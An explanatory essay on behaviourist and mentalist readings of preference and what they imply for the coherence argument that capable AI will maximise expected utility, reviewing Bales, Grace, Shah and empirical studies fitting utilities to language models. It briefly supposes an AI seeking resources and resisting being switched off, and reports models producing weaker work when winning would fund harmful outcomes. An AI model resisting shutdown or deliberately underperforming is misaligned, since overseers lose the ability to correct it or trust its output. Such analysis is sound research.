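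These arguments count against the view that preferences are just choices, but they don't show that whatever produces the choices consists of a credence and a utility for each outcome. A mechanism that fits Beck's description could produce consistent choices without containing anything that corresponds to a credence or a utility.

### The same preference from different causes

Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He thinks that a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt. To call salt soluble is to say that it dissolves in water, and we can know this without knowing the chemistry. Similarly, an agent with a certain preference will behave in a certain way in given circumstances. Because those circumstances include the agent's beliefs, preferences aren't just patterns of behaviour. But their underlying causes can vary and need not be psychological.

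The causes of a choice can vary even within one person. Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The first time someone offers it to him again, he feels sick. The second time, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and by the third he refuses out of habit. Guala says Tony has the same preference throughout.

Okasha's main example compares a person buying a car with a university committee hiring a lecturer. The buyer compares three cars in pairs and chooses whichever of the two is better on more counts. The committee has three candidates and takes a majority vote on each pair.

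| The car buyer's rankings | The committee's rankings |
|---|---|
| Comfort: X, then Y, then Z | First member: Smith, then Jones, then Brown |
| Speed: Z, then X, then Y | Second member: Brown, then Smith, then Jones |
| Price: Y, then Z, then X | Third member: Jones, then Brown, then Smith |

The buyer prefers car X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and the committee prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. Both violate transitivity in the same way. The buyer does so because comparing cars one feature at a time saves mental effort, and presenting the options differently might help. No committee member's thinking is at fault, and only a change in the voting rules would help.

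Biologists find preferences in agents much simpler than humans, such as hermit crabs, which are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one when they receive electric shocks. Guala concludes that we need psychology to explain the preferences of humans, but sociology for committees and engineering for robots.

A functionalist can accept nearly all of this and call the result mentalism, since functionalists count any state that plays the right role as mental, whatever it is made of. Guala objects that this makes the dispute trivial. Economists who want more psychology in their subject want research into how people decide, and calling the states of crabs and committees "mental" does not provide it. Hausman grants that preferences in other kinds of agent may have a different basis, and limits his own view to humans.

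Guala's position is close to Okasha's descriptive one for human beings, because human preferences have mostly psychological causes. But it also allows an option for other agents that Okasha's two readings leave out. A committee's preferences can be real and explain what it does, even if no one has a corresponding state of mind.

### When different numbers describe the same mind

Zynda's example from 2000 replaces each probability $p$ with $9p + 1$ without changing any preference, so mentalists had to say whether the two sets of numbers describe different minds. The philosopher Alan Hájek answered that rational credences have to obey the axioms of probability, and Zynda's numbers don't. Edward Elliott, in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, thinks this answer confuses credences with the numbers we use for them. The axioms apply to the numbers, but a credence is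 a state of a person, and there may be several ways to represent that state with numbers.

Elliott compares credence with length. We can measure two rods in metres and add the results to get their combined length. We could also represent the same facts by recording each length $x$ as $10^x$ and multiplying. Rods of 2 and 3 metres would then be recorded as 100 and 1,000, and their product, 100,000, is the entry for 5 metres.

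The same trick works for credences. Ana's 0.7 for rain becomes $10^{0.7}$, or about 5.01, and her 0.3 for dry weather becomes about 2.00. To value an act, we now raise each number to the power of the outcome's utility and multiply the results. If Ana gets the concert when it rains and works late when it doesn't, the value is $5.01^1 \times 2.00^0 = 5.01$. The dinner, which she gets in either case, has a value of $10^{0.7}$, which is also 5.01, so she is still indifferent between the two.

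Other redescriptions keep her preferences the same but seem to change her mental states. We could say that her credence in rain is 0.49, but that she treats each credence as if it were its square root. Or we could say that her credence is 0.5, but that every outcome matters 1.4 times as much to her in the rain and 0.6 times as much in dry weather. The arrangement is then worth 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7, as before.

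Elliott's test for telling these cases apart compares the theories behind the descriptions. Two theories are equivalent if we can convert each credence value in one into a credence value in the other, and separately do the same for utilities, so that every pairing of credences with utilities yields the same preferences before and after the conversion.

| Ana's credence in rain | What else changes | Same psychology as 0.7? |
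|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | Zynda's rule for valuing acts | Yes |
| 5.01 | Multiplying replaces adding | Yes |
| 0.49 | She has an attitude to risk | No |
| 0.5 | Outcomes matter more in the rain | No |

The description with 0.5 fails because the utilities need a correction that depends on her credences, so we can't convert utilities and credences separately. The one with 0.49 adds a third factor, attitude to risk, which expected utility theory doesn't have. For a behaviourist, all the rows are equivalent. Elliott's mentalist thinks the last two rows make different claims about her. To decide between them, the mentalist needs evidence other than her preferences, such as what she says when we ask how likely rain is.

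Elliott's test also bears on Ben if we apply it to utilities. Ben desired three outcomes at strengths of 0, 45 and 100 and ranked gambles by the expected square root of those strengths. We get the same ranking if we replace each strength with its square root and use the ordinary expectation rule. By Elliott's test, the two descriptions represent the same psychology, and there is no further fact about whether Ben is cautious or simply wants the middle outcome more than we thought. A mentalist who believes there is such a fact needs something besides Ben's preferences among gambles to fix the strengths. One candidate is his own judgement of whether getting the best outcome instead of the middle one matters more to him than getting the middle one instead of the worst. It matters more if the strengths are 0, 45 and 100, but less if they are the square roots.

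## What the two readings do to the argument that capable AI will maximise expected utility

Some researchers on AI risk expect sufficiently capable AI systems to maximise expected utility, even if nobody designs them to. Stephen Omohundro sketched the reasoning, known as the coherence argument, in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. The argument matters for safety because an agent that consistently pursues some outcome may be hard to stop if people want a different one. How much we can learn from the conclusion depends on what "utility" means.

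### From money pumps to a prediction

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays to trade it for the banana, then the carrot, then the apple again, which leaves it with the same apple and three pennies less.

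The philosopher Adam Bales breaks the coherence argument into three claims:

- An agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump.
- Advanced AI will not be open to money pumps.
- Knowing that advanced AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. Nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to remove a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk was one in ten or one in a billion. This isn't a sure loss, though it may look foolish, and an AI that regarded the outcome as infinitely bad might do it deliberately.

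Bales also doubts that AI developers will remove every exploitable preference. Developers want competent systems, but a flaw does no harm if nobody knows about it or can use it, and a swindler can still lie to an agent that obeys the axioms. Company boards still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, and this can produce cycles like those of the university committee. Acting as if one maximised expected utility over very finely described possibilities may require an impossible amount of computation. Bales thinks it more plausible that development will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially where someone is likely to exploit them.

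### If utilities only represent choices

On the behaviourist reading, maximising expected utility just means acting exactly as if one maximised it. Bales argues that we can infer nothing about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility in this sense.

Take the agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back. We can treat a banana after the first trade and a banana after the second as different outcomes. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 2 to having a banana at step one, a carrot at step two and an apple at step three, assigns 0 to having any other food at any step, and loses 1 unit of utility for each penny it pays. Making all three trades then yields 6 − 3 = 3. Keeping the apple throughout yields 2, stopping after one trade yields 1, and stopping after two yields 2. With these utilities, the agent did the best it could, and nobody exploited it.

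Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had used the same point against the coherence argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates it with a creature that twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to its doing whatever it does in each situation, and 0 to everything else, every twitch maximises its utility. Such descriptions are sometimes correct. For example, someone who flies to Paris and back ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

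We can't tell whether an agent has suffered a loss until we know what it wants. The rules that Broome, Pettit and Dreier proposed for distinguishing outcomes would block some redescriptions. But to apply Pettit's rule to an AI, for example, we would have to know which qualities of an outcome the AI cares about.

Credences leave further room. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues study language models that make medical diagnoses. If a model can only diagnose a disease or rule it out, and its credence in the disease is $p$, diagnosing it has the lower expected cost whenever

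$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed disease}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A model that diagnoses the disease with a credence of 0.3 must treat a missed disease as more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, but with a credence of 0.6 it could make the same diagnosis even if it treated a missed disease as the less serious error.

We can restore some content by limiting which utility functions an AI might have. Bales suggests studying current techniques, if future systems will develop from them, or arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. If an AI's utility rose with every game of chess it won, at any time and place, we could predict that it would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it win more games. But the coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to require almost no knowledge of future AI. Limiting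 the utility functions requires us to know roughly what the AI wants, and once we know that, the formal theory may add little.

A behaviourist can accept these limits without looking inside the machine. We might fit the simplest utility function to the choices we have seen and use it to predict the next one, as we predicted that Ana would find a new gamble exactly as good as the dinner. This works as long as whatever produces the choices stays the same. But people worry most about systems that have become much more capable or are operating outside the conditions they were trained in, and for these systems, two utility functions that fit every past choice may yield different predictions.

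### If utilities are inside the system

On the mentalist reading, an AI that maximises expected utility has real credences and desires and combines them by taking expectations. The twitching creature doesn't qualify unless it wants to twitch. We would learn far more from knowing that an AI maximises expected utility in this sense, but a representation theorem can't establish that it does.

Grace defends the coherence argument by appealing to internal states. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for 7, and then gives up the classes for a dollar off. It ends up paying 6 dollars for what it could have had for 5. Some utility function fits these choices. But suppose the program actually wants only a good membership and a low price, and weighs them differently each time it compares two offers. Then it is wasting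 money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and less wasteful programs may outcompete it.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple resolves the argument. Conflict inside a system can therefore help us predict its behaviour, even when it currently behaves like a system without conflict.

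Grace also points out that pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An agent might have no settled rate for trading blue balls for a red one, and accept anything between ten and fifteen. It is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire a desire for the exact sequence of trades it has been making. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, so Grace expects coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make the choices Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

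A commenter on the essay objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others, but this defines preferences by behaviour again. The commenter compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. Such a number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it wouldn't help them design an artificial liver. The example of the parked cars shows that internal differences can matter before anyone has defined them precisely, but not that a system which resolves its conflicts will contain anything like a utility function or take expectations.

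Shah replied that he had not meant to deny what Grace was defending. He agrees that if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, the argument can show why it might pursue them more consistently. He denies that intelligence alone implies caring about anything, and the theorems don't show that it does.

Elliott Thornley asks whether advanced AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales asks only whether we can model its behaviour that way. The difference affects the money pump argument for completeness. Suppose an AI has no preference between A and B and isn't indifferent between them either. It also has no preference between B and A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, and so end up worse off. Thornley answers that the AI could refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then swap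 A for B but refuse A-minus. An observer could fit a complete ranking to those two choices, with B at least as good as A and A better than A-minus, although the AI has no such ranking. Bales suspects that the money pump succeeds as an argument about how to model behaviour, while Thornley denies that it shows how the system decides.

### A change of meaning midway

Okasha's distinction between norms and descriptions suggests a further problem for some versions of the coherence argument. The application to AI is inferred from his conclusions and is not his own argument.

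Philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that an agent ought not to have certain preferences. If Okasha is right, a norm of this kind needs the behaviourist reading. But the coherence argument ends with a prediction, and Okasha prefers the mentalist reading for description. Someone who begins with the axioms and ends by imagining an AI driven by a stored utility function has changed the meaning of "utility". An AI could, like Ben, obey every axiom and still fail to maximise the expected strength of its desires.

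Bales doesn't make this mistake. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose throughout, and asks what development and competition will produce rather than what rationality requires. He says that whether a system calculates expected utilities or only acts as if it did makes no difference to prediction. This would be correct if we knew the right utility and probability functions and knew that they would continue to fit the system's choices.

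In practice we need a reason to expect a description that fits today to still fit after the system is retrained or put to a new use. Past choices provide some evidence, but knowing what process produces them would provide better evidence, because we could ask whether the change is likely to affect that process. So a prediction about behaviour alone can still depend on internal facts for its support. This agrees with Okasha, who calls the mentalist reading preferable for description, not indispensable. The internal facts need not be credences and utilities, since an agent's preferences can have other causes, as Guala argued about committees.

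### Beliefs inferred from competence

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can achieve and don't assume that it obeys the axioms. Their agent receives a goal made up of successive sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and acts in an environment it can fully observe. They suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. They then prove that we can work out from its choices the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

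$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

We give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its choice is evidence about which way is more likely to succeed, and we narrow down the probability by varying the alternatives, much as we found Ana's utilities by adjusting the odds on her ticket. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is at least half as reliable as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error in our estimate is at most 0.1.

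Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random movement and repeated the experiment ten times. As the agents became able to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of goal length. The error fell even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

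Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which might let us assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their result is that an agent that succeeds at long and varied tasks must have learned how its environment works, because its choices contain that information. The result doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, and it doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

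For a mentalist, this is progress on belief, and it doesn't rely on money pumps. But it doesn't help with desire, because the experimenters supply the goals.

### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to fit the formula

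$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

With the cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, the choice becomes more reliable as the gap between the averages grows. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

They also fitted utilities to lotteries and compared each lottery's utility with the expected utility of its prizes. The two match by construction in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but here the utility scale comes from how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, so they can differ. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This is evidence that the expectation rule describes those models' answers, if reliability of choice is a fair measure of strength of preference.

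The behaviourist reading doesn't require a utility function inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes the application of representation theorems to AI as a study of behaviour, because the theorems aren't used to analyse inner mechanisms. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) openly adopts the behaviourist approach and tests whether language models' choices are coherent, without attributing any particular internal computation to the models.

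Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the activations contain information about what the model will choose, but a probe can't show that the information causes the choice. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the choices change accordingly.

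Later studies have questioned how coherent the preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They took 100 outcomes, most almost unchanged from Mazeika's list, and wrote six variants of each, three with less of what made it worth choosing and three with more. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. The table gives the share of comparisons in which three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this condition.

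| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

One small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, so these figures don't show that the models choose haphazardly. But the largest model did worse than the middle one, which doesn't fit well with the claim that coherence grows with scale. All three models did better when they had time to reason.

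Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found more support for that claim. They defined preferences as dispositions to choose, and made 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. When the models picked which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models strongly favoured options in a certain position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for a set of occupational tasks, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for a behaviourist, but a mentalist would want to leave them out, since a habit of picking option A is little evidence of what a model wants.

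If the fitted utilities measure desires, they should also affect what models do outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only saying what they would choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities motivate effort. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer compared the entries.

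Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models could therefore have done better work, and the judges would have noticed.

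A behaviourist can easily accept this result, because the utilities only summarised answers to one kind of question. A mentalist might reply that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that wanting an outcome doesn't necessarily make anyone write better. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results counts against the first reply. When winning would fund something harmful, the entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no sponsor, so what the models read about the consequences did affect their work.
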